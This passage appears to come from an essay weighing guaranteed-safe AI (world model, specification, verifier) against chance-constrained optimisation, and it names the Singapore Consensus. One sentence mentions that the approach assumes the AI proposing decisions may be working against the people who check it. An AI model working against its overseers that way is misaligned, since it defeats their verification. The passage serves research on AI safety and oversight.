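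Dalrymple and colleagues trace their architecture's separation of world model, specification and verifier to a program that Newell and Simon published in 1961, and describe their aim as bringing existing approaches together and setting a research agenda. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities whose contributors include Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, similarly calls specifying, designing and verifying a system the "classic safety engineering framework".

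A chance constraint is useful only after someone has specified the constraint function g and the ambiguity set. For a reserve constraint this takes one line, but for an AI system that acts in the open world it is most of the problem. Guaranteed-safe AI makes this specification work its main subject. It also assumes that the system proposing the decisions may be working against the people who check them. Solvers for chance constraints were not designed to handle either difficulty, so defenders of guaranteed-safe AI can accept nearly everything sceptics say about the mathematics.

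The sceptic seems to be right about the bounds, and the defenders seem to be right about the purpose. But the best-developed parts of the defenders' programme are those that most closely resemble earlier methods, while specifications in ordinary language and AI-written world models remain proposals. A convincing demonstration would be an AI-written model that reveals a hazard missing from the engineers' own chance-constrained model of the same system.
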